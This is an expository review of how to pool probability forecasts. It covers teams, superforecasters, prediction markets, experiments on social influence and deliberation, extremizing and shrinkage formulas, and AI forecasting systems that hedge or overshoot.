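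Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reports that polling teams of up to 15 people was the most accurate method once an algorithm had combined the forecasts. That analysis left out the project's best forecasters, so they can't account for the result. Because the same experiment also polled people individually, this is the project's best evidence that teamwork improves pooled forecasts as well as individual ones. However, it doesn't separate the effect of teamwork from that of the extra instruction and motivation that came with it.

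The market was a weak comparison, though, because its traders could deal only with each other, which works badly when there are few of them. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared it with a newer design in which a program always quotes a price. In the third season the newer market did better, scoring 0.211 against 0.245. In the fourth season it scored 0.215 and ordinary team polls scored 0.203, a difference that chance could explain.

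Even that small lead depended on the formula. A simple average of the same team members' forecasts scored 0.228, worse than the market. The formula used only the most recent fifth of the forecasts, gave the most accurate member about 16 times the weight of a middling one, and extremized the result. Its settings came from earlier seasons, so they were not tuned to these questions.

The project therefore had people deliberate within teams and used a formula to pool their individual forecasts across teams. The elite teams also had reasons not to share information with other teams, so one team's mistake was less likely to spread. This arrangement gets some of the benefit of discussion and keeps some of the independence that makes averaging work.

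### Teams of the best forecasters

After the first year, the project put the top 2 per cent of its forecasters, 60 people, in five teams of twelve and called them superforecasters. In the second year, their scores averaged 0.25 in a question's first week and 0.07 in its last, while ordinary trained teams averaged 0.40 and 0.16.

This comparison wasn't randomized, and selection clearly explains some of the difference. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that superforecasters kept up their accuracy two years in a row, although top performers have usually had some luck and would be expected to fall back the next year. They also worked much harder. They made 7.8 forecasts per question in the second year, while members of ordinary teams made 1.6, and they answered 95 questions each instead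 of 61. The paper concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

To estimate the effect of elite teams, Horowitz and colleagues compared forecasters who just made the top 2 per cent, and so were invited to join one, with forecasters who just missed it. The two groups were about equally skilled, and luck largely decided who made the cut, so the invitation is the likely cause of any difference between them a year later. Invited forecasters did better the next year by 0.265 standard deviations (standard error 0.035). This estimate includes people who declined the invitation, so it doesn't just reflect the keenness of those who accepted.

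That is good evidence that being on an elite team made people better forecasters. But an invitation brought training, a flattering title and very able, committed teammates, and we can't tell from this method which of these helped. Horowitz and colleagues acknowledge that it also can't separate the effect of extra information from that of better analysis. And because it measures individuals, it doesn't show how much an elite team adds to a pooled forecast.

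By its fourth season, the project had enough elite forecasters to put 139 in teams and 122 in a market, where they traded without discussion.

| Pooled Brier score, season four (136 questions) | Ordinary forecasters | Elite forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market, no discussion | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team polls, pooled by the full formula | 0.203 | 0.156 |

Selecting better forecasters improved the score by more than 0.04 in both systems. Moving elite forecasters from the market to teams improved it by 0.017, which wasn't statistically significant. Part of that gap came from the formula rather than discussion, because it extremized the polls but not the market prices. When Atanasov and colleagues extremized the prices by the same amount, the elite market's score improved to 0.161. Selection mattered so much that a simple average of any two elite teams they sampled, about 24 to 28 people,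 beat the full formula applied to all 430 ordinary team members.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, elite forecasters weren't assigned at random. Of the 107 who had been in elite teams the year before, 85 chose to stay in teams, and most of the elite traders had come from markets. Second, a market doesn't aggregate forecasts independently, because every trader sees the price and can learn from it. Even so, these numbers make it hard to believe that discussion made the elite teams so good.

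### When does talking help?

The tournament can't show a team's pooled forecast just before and just after a conversation, but a laboratory experiment in *Wise teamwork* (Silver, Mellers and Tetlock, 2021) can. Participants estimated quantities such as the diameter of Neptune or the population of Madagascar, without phones. Each person privately entered an estimate and a confidence rating, talked in a small group for two or three minutes, and then privately entered a new estimate. The group didn't have to agree. Silver and colleagues compared the average estimates before and after the conversation.

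People improved on some questions, stayed the same on others, and got much worse on others. Whether the more confident members were also the more accurate ones predicted the result. Silver and colleagues call this collective confidence calibration, and it predicted improvement even after they accounted for how much the group knew to begin with. It depends on members' relative confidence, so a group of very unsure people can do well if the least unsure person has the best answer.

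Suppose, for example, that the true answer is 100 and four people say 90, 60, 50 and 40, which average 60. If the person who said 90 is the most confident and the others move halfway towards 90, the average rises to 75. If the person who said 40 is the most confident and the others move halfway towards 40, it falls to 50. As in Dalkey's account, the result depends on who holds out, and here that is the most confident person.

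People are bad at noticing whether discussion has made their forecasts more accurate. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Silver said that groups became more confident about 90 per cent of the time, but more accurate only about 55 or 60 per cent of the time. Mellers suggested it might help if members thought of a reason they could be wrong, heard everyone's estimate, and changed their own only if they trusted the reasons for doing so. The researchers were still testing this advice at the time.

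The experiment is a limited guide to forecasting. Talking about Neptune for a few minutes without access to sources is very different from sharing news about an election for months. Silver and colleagues also observed rather than manipulated whether groups had well-placed confidence, so something else about the groups that had it might explain why they improved.

Still, it suggests one reason the tournament's teams might have done better than a group of strangers in a laboratory. Their members could look up each other's past scores, so they had a better way than confidence to judge whom to believe. Neither the tournament nor the experiment tested this by showing the scores to some teams and hiding them from others.

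## Does seeing other people's estimates improve or spoil a crowd?

The teams in the Good Judgment Project shared news, arguments and numbers together, so we can't tell from their results what effect each had. Laboratory studies are more controlled. In the usual design, people estimate a quantity privately, see other people's answers, and estimate again. Since 2011 researchers have disagreed about whether combining the second answers gives a more accurate estimate than combining the first.

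### A narrower crowd

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students at ETH Zürich into twelve groups of twelve and asked them six questions about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy and the number of murders there in 2006. The students estimated each quantity five times in a row and earned money for every estimate within 40 per cent of the truth. Between estimates, each group saw its average answer on two of the questions, every member's answer on two others, and nothing on the remaining two.

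When the students saw no feedback, their answers stayed about as spread out as before. Either kind of feedback made the answers more similar but barely changed the error of the group's average.

Feedback also left the truth nearer the edge of the group's answers. Lorenz and colleagues counted the answers above the truth and the answers below it and took the smaller number. This number ranges from six, when the truth lies in the middle of the twelve answers, to zero, when everyone erred in the same direction. Feedback lowered it by about one. The students who saw other people's answers also became more confident than those who didn't. Dalkey's Delphi panels had also converged more than their accuracy justified.

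The crowd's average improved very slightly when students saw the group's mean, but this was because of how the average was calculated. Most people guessed too low and a few guessed far too high. Switzerland has 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, and the mean of the first guesses was 2,644. Lorenz and colleagues therefore scored the crowd by its geometric mean (the average of the logarithms, turned back into a number), which was 132. But the students saw the ordinary mean, and moving towards it raised the geometric mean, which had started below the true value on all six questions. The crowd's error shrank as a result, although the students had learned little about Switzerland.

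### What convergence does to an average

Models of opinion change usually assume that people move part of the way from their own estimate to the one they see. *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions* writes the rule as

new estimate = old estimate + w × (other estimate − old estimate),

where w is 0 for someone who ignores the other estimate and 1 for someone who adopts it.

Suppose three forecasters estimate 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and each moves halfway to the group's mean. Their estimates become 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so the mean is still 0.5 but the spread has halved. The last column of the table shows what happens if the highest forecaster doesn't move.

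| | Before | All move halfway | The 0.7 forecaster stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Average Brier score of the members, if yes | 0.277 | 0.257 | 0.233 |
| Brier score of the mean, if yes | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.218 |
| Brier score of the mean, if no | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.284 |

If estimates converge without changing their average, the average is exactly as accurate as before. But someone who sees only the revised estimates of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 will think the forecasters started out closer to agreement than they did.

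A gain or a loss has to come from unequal moves. If forecaster i starts at xᵢ and moves a fraction λᵢ of the way to the mean, the mean changes by

−cov(λ, x),

the covariance between how far people move and how high they started, with its sign reversed. The mean rises when the people with low forecasts move more than the people with high ones. Dalkey's holdouts are a special case in which some of the fractions are zero.

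The middle column also explains much of the dispute. The members' average score improved but the pooled forecast did not, because narrowing the spread around an unchanged mean always lowers the members' average squared error. Experiments that score individuals will therefore tend to find a benefit from seeing other people's answers, even where scoring the average may show none.

### Gains for individuals and gains for the crowd

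The first replies to Lorenz and colleagues did score individuals. In a 2011 letter, Farrell compared what the students would have earned before and after the exchange, and found that they would have earned more afterward because their estimates were less spread out. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, ran an experiment with 92 to 96 undergraduates in each of three conditions. All answered 16 questions, such as what share of American deaths heart disease causes, or how tall the tallest building is. Some answered twice on their own. The rest saw a table of the first estimates from their group of 8 to 10 people, chatted online for 90 seconds, and answered again privately.

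People working alone did not get significantly better on any of the 16 questions, while those who had chatted improved on 12. Gürçay and colleagues also reanalysed the Zürich data using their own measure of accuracy and concluded that social influence had helped there too.

They describe this as a gain for the crowd's pooled estimate. But their question-by-question tests compare the errors of individuals, which tend to fall simply because estimates converge, and the spread shrank on at least 13 of the 16 questions in both chatting conditions. Their analysis of who changed their answers is better evidence of a real gain. The person with the best first answer changed it less than the others did on 12 questions, and the person with the worst changed it more on all 16. Such changes can move the average towards the truth. Even so, the groups' pooled second estimate was less accurate than their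 best member's first estimate.

Unlike the Zürich students, these participants did not become consistently more confident. Paying them for the group's accuracy instead of their own made no overall difference. Raters sorted the chat messages into types. Groups whose members said they had changed their minds did somewhat better, but all the types together explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

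Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, measured the accuracy of the group's mean directly. They ran 26 online networks of 40 people each, plus eight control groups whose members revised alone. People guessed the calories in a photographed meal, the number of sweets in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Those in the networks then revised twice after seeing their neighbours' average answer. In half of the networks, everyone had four neighbours. The other half were stars, in which one person saw the average of everyone else's answers and everyone else saw only that person's answer.

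In the networks with equal influence, the error of the mean fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations of the first answers, with a decrease in 12 of the 13 networks. The spread fell much more, from 0.96 to 0.55. Each person had the same number of neighbours, so the mean would not have changed if everyone had moved the same fraction of the way towards their neighbours' average. It improved because people with better first answers moved less. In the star networks, whether the crowd improved depended on whether the person in the centre was accurate.

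An 11 per cent cut in error on questions about jars and hats is a modest gain, and Becker did not find it again in a similar experiment with financial forecasts. Those groups converged on the mean of their first answers, so individuals became more accurate but the average barely changed. The effect may have been too small to detect in noisy market data. But if good first guesses depend heavily on luck, the people who made them also have no particular reason to hold firm.

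### One minute of argument

In all but the chatroom experiment, people saw numbers without reasons. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, let people argue. The speaker at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires asked an audience of 5,180 eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and allowed 20 seconds for each. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them, after which everyone answered all eight again alone. The main analysis covers the 1,400 people in the 280 groups with complete answer sheets.

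The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49 per cent less error than the average of all 1,400 first answers. Accuracy improved by less than 3 per cent on the questions that the groups had not discussed, so the gain didn't come from thinking twice. Navajas and colleagues also simulated seven simple rules for combining the first answers, including the median and an average weighted by confidence. The real groups beat them all, so they didn't seem to be using a simple rule.

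Twenty people can beat 1,400 because nearly all of a large crowd's error is shared bias. Suppose the crowd tends to guess 10 units too low. Adding people averages out the scatter, but the expected squared error never falls below 100. If debate halves the bias to 5, and the groups' answers have a standard deviation of 16, the average of four groups has an expected squared error of 25 + 256/4 = 89. These numbers are invented, but Navajas and colleagues did find that the groups' agreed answers were less biased than the average of the same members' first answers.

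The evidence is weaker than an audience of 5,180 suggests, because the groups discussed only four questions. The very small p-values come from drawing 1,000 random samples from that same audience, so they are little evidence that other questions would give the same result. A follow-up with 100 students found the same advantage, but it used the same questions.

Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, putting 500 people in chatrooms in groups of four. The groups' agreed answers had a normalised error of 0.72, compared with 1.18 for the average of the members' first answers. Transcripts showed that some groups pooled their numbers, while others started afresh and broke the problem into parts, for example by treating the Eiffel Tower as a building of 100 storeys, each 3.5 metres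 high. Groups that broke problems down more made smaller errors, though the correlation was only about 0.2.

They then randomly assigned 60 new groups either to break the problem down or to share and combine their first estimates. Breaking it down worked slightly better, though the difference was barely statistically significant. In another experiment, people told to use the method in a group improved more than people told to use it alone.

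This is a better argument for discussion than the number-sharing experiments offer, because the groups produced an answer that no formula could have derived from their first estimates. Forecasters can also break a question into parts, such as the chance that a bill leaves committee and the chance that it then passes a vote. But they can't look up either probability, whereas most people know roughly how high a storey is.

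### Keeping the groups apart

When the Buenos Aires crowd debated in groups, answers within each group moved closer together, but the groups moved further apart. To test how much this separation mattered, Navajas and colleagues averaged the final private answers of people who had debated together and compared the result with the average for the same number of people, each from a different group. The average drawn from different groups had 26 per cent less error.

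The reason follows from the formula for correlated errors. Suppose m groups of k people debate separately. Afterwards, errors within a group have correlation r, and errors in different groups are unrelated. As a share of one person's error variance, the variance of the overall mean is

[r + (1 − r)/k] / m.

| Twenty people, r = 0.9 among those who talk | Variance left |
|---|---|
| One discussion among all twenty | 0.91 |
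| Four separate discussions among five | 0.23 |
| No discussion, errors unrelated | 0.05 |

Keeping the groups separate preserves most of the benefit of averaging, but still leaves more scatter than having no discussion at all. Independence between groups therefore can't explain the gain in Buenos Aires, because the audience was most independent before anyone spoke, and its average was worse then. Discussion reduced people's shared bias, and separation kept new errors that arose in one group's discussion from spreading to the others. One group's answer was no better than the average of five people's first answers, and the advantage became clear only in the average of three or four groups.

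The experiment had no condition in which groups could hear each other, so it doesn't directly test what happens when they can. An online experiment with real geopolitical questions came closer. Volunteers searched for information under time pressure before forecasting, and crowds made up of small independent groups did better than undivided crowds.

In *Democratic forecast*, Dezecache and colleagues (2022) applied the consensus method to predictions instead of known facts. They asked untrained people to make predictions alone, then discuss them in small groups and agree on an answer. The average of as few as two agreed predictions was more accurate than the average of 100 individual ones. This suggests that, as in Buenos Aires, the individuals shared an error that adding more individuals couldn't remove.

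How well the small-group method carries over to estimating the probability of news events depends on how independent the groups can be. Groups that read the same coverage will miss the same things even if they never meet. Researchers have since tried versions of the method with language models, where this problem is likely to be worse.

Collecting people's private answers after a discussion may be better than collecting each group's consensus. In the Buenos Aires experiment, the private answers were more accurate overall, although this varied by question. This favours procedures such as the IDEA protocol, in which people talk and then answer alone.

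### Which crowds gain

*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), which models people as particles that pull on one another, calls the question of whether influence helps or harms "ill-defined". The answer depends on how accurate and varied the crowd's initial estimates are. If the crowd is already centred on the truth, sharing estimates cannot improve its average, since any change would make it less accurate.

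Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, tested a version of this idea on data from four experiments with 2,885 people, including those of Lorenz and Becker. When the first answers followed something like a bell curve, groups did better with influence spread evenly. When a few answers were wildly high, concentrated influence did better. They treat the crowd's estimate as

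ω × (one person's estimate) + (1 − ω) × (everyone's mean),

where ω runs from 0 for equal influence to 1 for a dictator. If 49 people guess 100 and one guesses 100,000, the mean is 2,098. Giving a third of the influence to a randomly chosen person will usually bring the estimate down to 1,432, which is closer to the 49.

One time in fifty, however, the random choice falls on the person who guessed 100,000, and the estimate jumps to 34,732. Almaatouq and colleagues measure how often concentrated influence gets closer to the truth, and it does better here on that measure, though it would do worse on average squared error. The median would have given 100 without anyone talking. Social influence helps on such questions partly by correcting for a bad choice of pooling formula, and forecasters who state probabilities have less need of that correction because nobody can answer above 1.

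Whether sharing estimates helps a crowd depends partly on whether it brings in better information. Jayles (2017) controlled this by secretly adding virtual participants who always gave the true answer, which set how much correct information went into the averages people saw. Groups could improve after seeing these averages, by an amount that depended on the quality and quantity of the information in them.

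The opposite happens when most people share the same mistake. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* used questions with a single compelling wrong answer, and groups exchanging answers in a Delphi-like procedure easily settled on it, even though they could have worked out the right one by logic. Participants who at first answered that they weren't sure learned more from the exchange than those who began with a confident mistake. A forecaster can express the same uncertainty with a probability near 0.5, which a yes-or-no vote doesn't allow.

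## When should a pooled forecast be made more extreme?

An average of forecasts always lies between the lowest and the highest of them. When each forecaster knows only part of the evidence, the combined evidence can justify a forecast outside that range. The usual remedy is extremizing, which moves the pooled forecast further from 50 per cent. How far to move it depends on how much information the forecasters share, which deliberation changes.

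### Two forecasters and two clues

Suppose two forecasters start by giving an event even odds. Each then finds a clue that is three times as likely to appear if the event will happen as if it won't. Each triples the odds to 3 to 1 and forecasts 75 per cent, so the mean, median and log-odds mean are all 75 per cent. If the clues are independent given the outcome, someone who knew both would triple the odds twice, to 9 to 1, and forecast 90 per cent. If both forecasters found the same clue, 75 per cent is right.

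Two clues are separate in this sense if, once we know whether the event happens, seeing one doesn't change how likely the other is. Two newspaper reports of the same leak are not separate.

Suppose each clue points to yes before 75 per cent of the events that happen and 25 per cent of those that don't, and otherwise points to no. Each forecaster then answers either 75 or 25 per cent, and is perfectly calibrated over many questions. But when both answer 75 per cent, the event happens 90 per cent of the time, so their average is underconfident even though neither forecaster is. Peng and colleagues credit Ranjan and Gneiting with the general point that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts can still need recalibrating.

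The standard correction multiplies the average log-odds by a factor a:

pooled log-odds = a × (mean of the members' log-odds).

This is the same as taking the odds that correspond to the mean log-odds and raising them to the power a. Here the mean log-odds is ln 3, or 1.10. With a = 2 it becomes 2.20, which corresponds to odds of 9 to 1.

| Situation | Each forecast | Right answer | Pooled with a = 1 | Pooled with a = 2 |
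|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clues, no exchange | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| Same clue, no exchange | 75% | 75% | 75% | 90% |
| Separate clues, after an exchange | 90% | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| Same clue, after an exchange | 75% | 75% | 75% | 90% |

If the forecasters with separate clues share them, both say 90 per cent. Applying a = 2 to those answers squares the odds again, from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1, which counts each clue twice.

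The penalty for that depends on the scoring rule. When the true chance is 0.9, a forecast of 0.9 has an expected Brier score of 0.090. Leaving the forecast at 0.75 raises that to 0.113, and counting the clues twice raises it to 0.098. Under log loss, counting the clues twice is the worse error, with an expected score of 0.45, compared with 0.40 for leaving the forecast at 0.75 and 0.33 for the correct forecast.

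When the clues are separate, a formula can reach the same 90 per cent as a conversation, but someone has to know in advance that they are separate. Forecasters who talk can find that out for themselves. A study comparing the two routes can go wrong by using the same value of a before and after discussion. If it uses a = 1 in both rounds, it credits discussion with a rise from 75 to 90 per cent that extremizing could have produced. If it uses a = 2 in both, it makes discussion look worse than it was, because it extremizes forecasts that already combine the clues.

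Most panels fall somewhere between separate clues and the same clue. Suppose n forecasters hold evidence that we measure in log-odds, and a share o of the average forecaster's evidence is common to everyone, while the rest is separate. The average counts the common part in full but only one nth of the total of the separate parts, so the right factor is

a = 1 + (n − 1)(1 − o).

Two forecasters who share half their evidence need a factor of 1.5, and ten who share four fifths of it need 2.8. Ten who share no evidence would need a factor of 10. If each of those ten said 75 per cent, the pooled odds would be 59,049 to 1, which is extreme enough to cast doubt on whether their evidence was really separate.

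*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) develops this idea into a full model of partial information, in which forecasters disagree because they have different information or use it differently. For example, two people may read the same article about a presidential election but rely on different parts of it. In one version of the model, we can calculate the best way to pool forecasts, and the right amount of extremizing depends on how diverse the forecasters' information is.

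### Away from which starting point?

Multiplying log-odds by *a* pushes a forecast away from 50 per cent, because even odds have a logarithm of zero. This is correct only if the forecasters started at even odds. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* describes extremizing more precisely as moving a forecast directly away from the prior, the probability one would assign before seeing evidence specific to the question.

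The difference can reverse the correction. Suppose events of some kind happen 10 per cent of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9. Two forecasters with separate clues each triple the odds, to 3 to 9, and say 25 per cent. Both clues together make the odds 9 to 9, or 50 per cent. Extremizing away from 50 per cent with a = 2 turns their 25 per cent into 10 per cent, as if neither had found anything. The formula should measure the distance from the prior's log-odds, L₀:

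pooled log-odds = L₀ + a × (mean log-odds − L₀).

With L₀ at 10 per cent and a = 2, the formula gives the correct answer, 50 per cent. It also covers shrinkage, since a factor below 1 pulls the forecast back toward the prior.

### Why human averages are too cautious

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that extremizing improved pooled forecasts in first-year data from the Good Judgment Project. This surprised them, and at first they attributed it to the probability scale being bounded at 0 and 1. If the best forecast is 0.9, an error can raise it by at most 0.1 but can lower it by as much as 0.9. Three forecasters who err by −2, 0 and +2 on the log-odds scale would answer 0.55, 0.90 and 0.99, which average 0.81.

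That can't be the whole explanation, because the median in this example is still 0.90, and Baron and colleagues found that the median of real forecasts also needed extremizing. They proposed that forecasters hold back because they know they lack information. Someone whose few pieces of evidence all point to yes might still say 60 per cent, because the evidence they haven't seen could point to no. This caution can improve an individual's score. But other members of the group have some of the missing evidence, so the pooled forecast should be more extreme than a typical member's. In the model, each forecaster multiplies their log-odds by some fraction c, and multiplying by 1/c undoes this.

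Simulated forecasts behaved as this account predicts. The best factor for the median was exactly 1/c regardless of how much random error the simulation included, while the best factor for the mean was higher than 1/c whenever there was random error. Comparing the two factors therefore gives an idea of how much each cause contributes to the problem.

Baron and colleagues then found the factors that worked best on 80 yes-or-no questions, with forecasters divided by how they rated their own expertise.

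| Group | Best a for the mean | Fall in Brier score | Best a for the median | Fall in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher self-rated expertise | 2.43 | 21% | 1.78 | 9% |
| Lower self-rated expertise | 3.08 | 29% | 2.34 | 17% |

The self-rated experts' pooled forecasts needed less extremizing, as one would expect if they felt they were missing less information. The less expert group's pooled score was worse than the experts' before extremizing but better afterward. That would make sense if its members' evidence overlapped less, but Baron and colleagues did not test this.

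These gains are an upper estimate. Baron and colleagues chose each factor on the same questions they used to score it. They also left out as misleading one question whose average forecast was on the wrong side of 50 per cent. Extremizing makes forecasts worse on such questions, so leaving one out favours a higher factor.

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, model how experts arrive at probabilities and derive a formula with one adjustable parameter, which sets the strength of extremizing. They work with log-odds, so the ends of the probability scale don't distort the average, and they tested the formula on forecasts from more than 1,300 experts. Having only one parameter reduces but doesn't remove the risk of overfitting, which means tuning the formula so closely to old questions that it fails on new ones. *Principled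 extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that extremizing gives the analyst an extra number to choose.

Douven notes that some people describe the log-odds mean as an extremized forecast, because it tends to lie further from 50 per cent than the plain mean. It corrects the distortion at the ends of the scale, but it can't add up separate evidence. The log-odds mean of two 75 per cent forecasts is 75 per cent, even if they rest on different evidence.

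### Did teams need less extremizing?

Pooled forecasts should need less extremizing when team members share their evidence than when people work alone. The tournament tested teams and extremizing together, but its published results only partly settle whether this is true.

Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012), in *The Good Judgment Project*, averaged the first year's forecasts and extremized the result by a factor of between 3 and 4. They chose this factor by studying individual predictions. They also gave more weight to better forecasters and discounted old forecasts, but extremizing helped more than either. As in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, teams beat the market only after such adjustments.

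Teams that exchanged reasons for months still produced averages that were too close to 50 per cent. One likely cause is that the pool combined many teams, whose members shared evidence with each other but not with other teams, leaving separate evidence to combine. Atanasov and colleagues found that extremizing also improved the scores of the market of elite forecasters, even though every trader could see the price.

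We can't tell from this how much less extremizing teams needed, because Ungar and colleagues don't report separate best factors for teams and for people working alone. The closest evidence is the smaller factor for Baron's self-rated experts, but self-rated expertise measures how much people think they know, not whether they have talked with each other.

Ungar and colleagues also suggest that if all the forecasters give the same answer, it may be best not to extremize at all. Baron and colleagues, several of them the same people, argue that if everyone says 0.6 for different reasons, much higher confidence is justified. Both can be right, because extremizing should be greatest when forecasters agree after reading separate evidence, and may be unnecessary when they have just talked to each other. The forecasts look identical in both cases, so an organiser needs to know how the group reached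 them.

### AI forecasters that hedge

A leading AI system applies the same correction for a partly different reason. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, from Bridgewater AIA Labs, in which ten copies of a model each search the news and forecast alone. A supervisor model then looks for disagreements among their reasons and runs more searches to resolve them. The supervisor's new forecast replaces the mean of the ten only if the supervisor is highly confident in it.

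The last step is Platt scaling, a common method of recalibration that multiplies a forecast's log-odds by one number and may add another. Alur and colleagues only multiply, using √3 (about 1.73), a value Neyman and Roughgarden proposed in 2022. This turns 0.6 into 0.67, 0.7 into 0.81 and 0.9 into 0.98. Alur and colleagues show that applying this step to the mean of the log-odds is mathematically identical to extremizing that mean.

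| 498 questions from the ForecastBench test | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One copy's forecast, chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten copies, no correction | 0.1140 |
| Platt scaling, factor learned on a different set of questions | 0.1104 |
| Log-odds mean with factor √3 | 0.1085 |
| Platt scaling with factor √3 | 0.1076 |
| Median of human superforecasters | 0.1110 |

The correction improved the score by more than averaging ten copies did, and took the system from slightly behind the superforecasters to slightly ahead. The final lead was small enough to be chance. Alur and colleagues point out that a fair comparison should extremize the human forecasts too. Even with the best factor for the superforecasters, 1.72, they trailed the AI system. The best factor for the AI system would have been 2.27, but Alur and colleagues did not use it because that would have meant fitting the factor to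 the test.

Alur and colleagues argue that forecasts need correction because models hedge. A model may answer 0.6 when about 0.85 is justified, or 0.95 when nothing is in doubt, with the explanation that unexpected things might happen. They suspect that the hedging comes from training on human ratings of the model's answers. Telling the models to hedge less had little effect, so they corrected the forecasts numerically instead.

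Unlike the human problem that Baron and colleagues describe, hedging makes each forecast wrong, not just their average, so a single copy's forecast would need the correction too. But the ten copies also searched separately and may have found different articles, so some of the gain could come from combining evidence. The comparison doesn't separate the two causes, and the difference matters for deliberation. If models share their evidence, the pooled forecast no longer needs to be made more extreme to combine it, but the models may still hedge.

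Extremizing helps most with moderately confident forecasts that are on the right side of 50 per cent. The largest gains came from forecasts between 20 and 40 per cent and between 60 and 80 per cent. Extremizing a forecast on the wrong side moves it further from the truth.

The factor √3 also doesn't always improve accuracy. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied it to the average of another set of language-model forecasts, and the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The forecasts also became less consistent. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, and the squared error in that sum rose by 61 per cent.

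### AI forecasters that overshoot

Li and colleagues had to correct in the opposite direction. The copies of GPT-5.4-mini in their system, InfoDelphi, gave too many high probabilities to events that didn't happen. After averaging the copies' final forecasts into p, they calculate

final forecast = 0.30 + w × (p − 0.30),

where w is 0.5 if p is above 0.30 and 0.8 if it is not. High forecasts therefore lose half their distance from 0.30, and low ones lose a fifth.

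| Average of the copies | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After shrinkage | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The formula never produces a forecast above 0.65 or below 0.06, even when the copies are certain, so it would be a poor rule for a question whose answer is nearly settled. It worked on these questions because most of them resolved No and the model's confidence in Yes was often misplaced.

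Shrinkage lowered the Brier score from 0.165 to 0.158 on the 250 prediction-market questions. Li and colleagues chose the three constants using results from those same questions, so a better test is a second set of 231 questions, on which they kept the constants unchanged and the score fell from 0.221 to 0.201.

They also applied the formula to the nine rival methods, and it improved every one on both sets. One rival was their own version of Alur's procedure, with ten copies and a supervisor, and its score on the 250 questions fell from 0.190 to 0.165. Nearly the same procedure therefore needed extremizing in one study and shrinkage in the other. The studies used different models and different questions, and Li's copies read a fixed collection of documents instead of searching for their own, so we can't tell which difference mattered most.

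Li and colleagues also fitted Platt scaling to their forecasts. The best factors were 0.56 on one set and 0.38 on the other, both well below 1. Because the fitted formulas also include an added constant, the forecast they leave unchanged is not 50 per cent but about 0.24 for the first set and 0.34 for the second. These values are close to the actual shares of Yes outcomes, 0.23 and 0.36, so the scaling pulled forecasts roughly toward the base rate of each set.

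### Why shared reading can call for shrinkage

When several models read the same documents, they have no separate evidence to combine, so the main argument for extremizing doesn't apply. They may also misread the documents in the same way. News coverage can be especially misleading, because articles about a possible event tend to focus on how it might happen. Li tells the models in their instructions that questions asking whether something will happen by a certain date resolve No more often than the surrounding discussion suggests.

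A simple model shows why averaging doesn't solve this. Measure every forecast as a distance from the prior in log-odds. Suppose the distance that the documents justify varies from question to question with variance V, and each model adds a misreading of its own with variance U. If both follow bell curves and the misreadings of any two models correlate at r, the best factor for the average of n models is

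a = V / (V + U × [r + (1 − r)/n]).

The bracket is the standard formula for the variance left after averaging. Suppose V and U are equal. The factor for one model is then 0.5. For ten models whose misreadings are unrelated, it is 0.91, because averaging has removed most of the error. For ten models whose misreadings correlate at 0.9, it is 0.52, almost the same as for one model. Their agreement makes the forecast look well supported, but it adds little evidence because they mostly share the same errors.

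Careful human forecasters apply this discount themselves, making less extreme forecasts when the evidence is thin. The formula that pools their forecasts has to undo some of that caution, but it has to add caution when it pools forecasts from a model that hasn't applied the discount.

Results from Li and colleagues fit this account. When three copies read all the documents and saw each other's forecasts, shrinkage improved the Brier score by 0.017 on the 250 questions. When each copy had some documents to itself and they exchanged only arguments, the improvement was 0.007. On the question about Sabrina Carpenter, copies that had all read the interview settled on 0.68. Shrinkage would have lowered that to 0.49, roughly halving the Brier score, because the event didn't happen.

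The prior has to match the base rate of the questions. Li and colleagues reweighted their data to imitate question sets with base rates from 10 to 90 per cent. They estimated the new prior from 30 sample questions and kept the two weights unchanged. Shrinkage helped at every base rate they tried, although on the prediction-market questions the gain at a 30 per cent base rate was only from 0.186 to 0.184. Keeping the prior at 0.30 on a set where most answers are Yes would pull good forecasts in the wrong direction.

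### Setting the factor when forecasters have talked

An organiser can't reuse an extremising factor from independent forecasts on deliberated ones. If the factor made up for evidence scattered among the members, it will be too large once they have successfully shared that evidence. If it made up for hedging, it may still be right after the discussion. If the members shared a misreading and the discussion reinforced it, the pooled forecast may need more shrinkage than before. It is safer to fit a separate factor for each method on past questions and score both methods on new ones.

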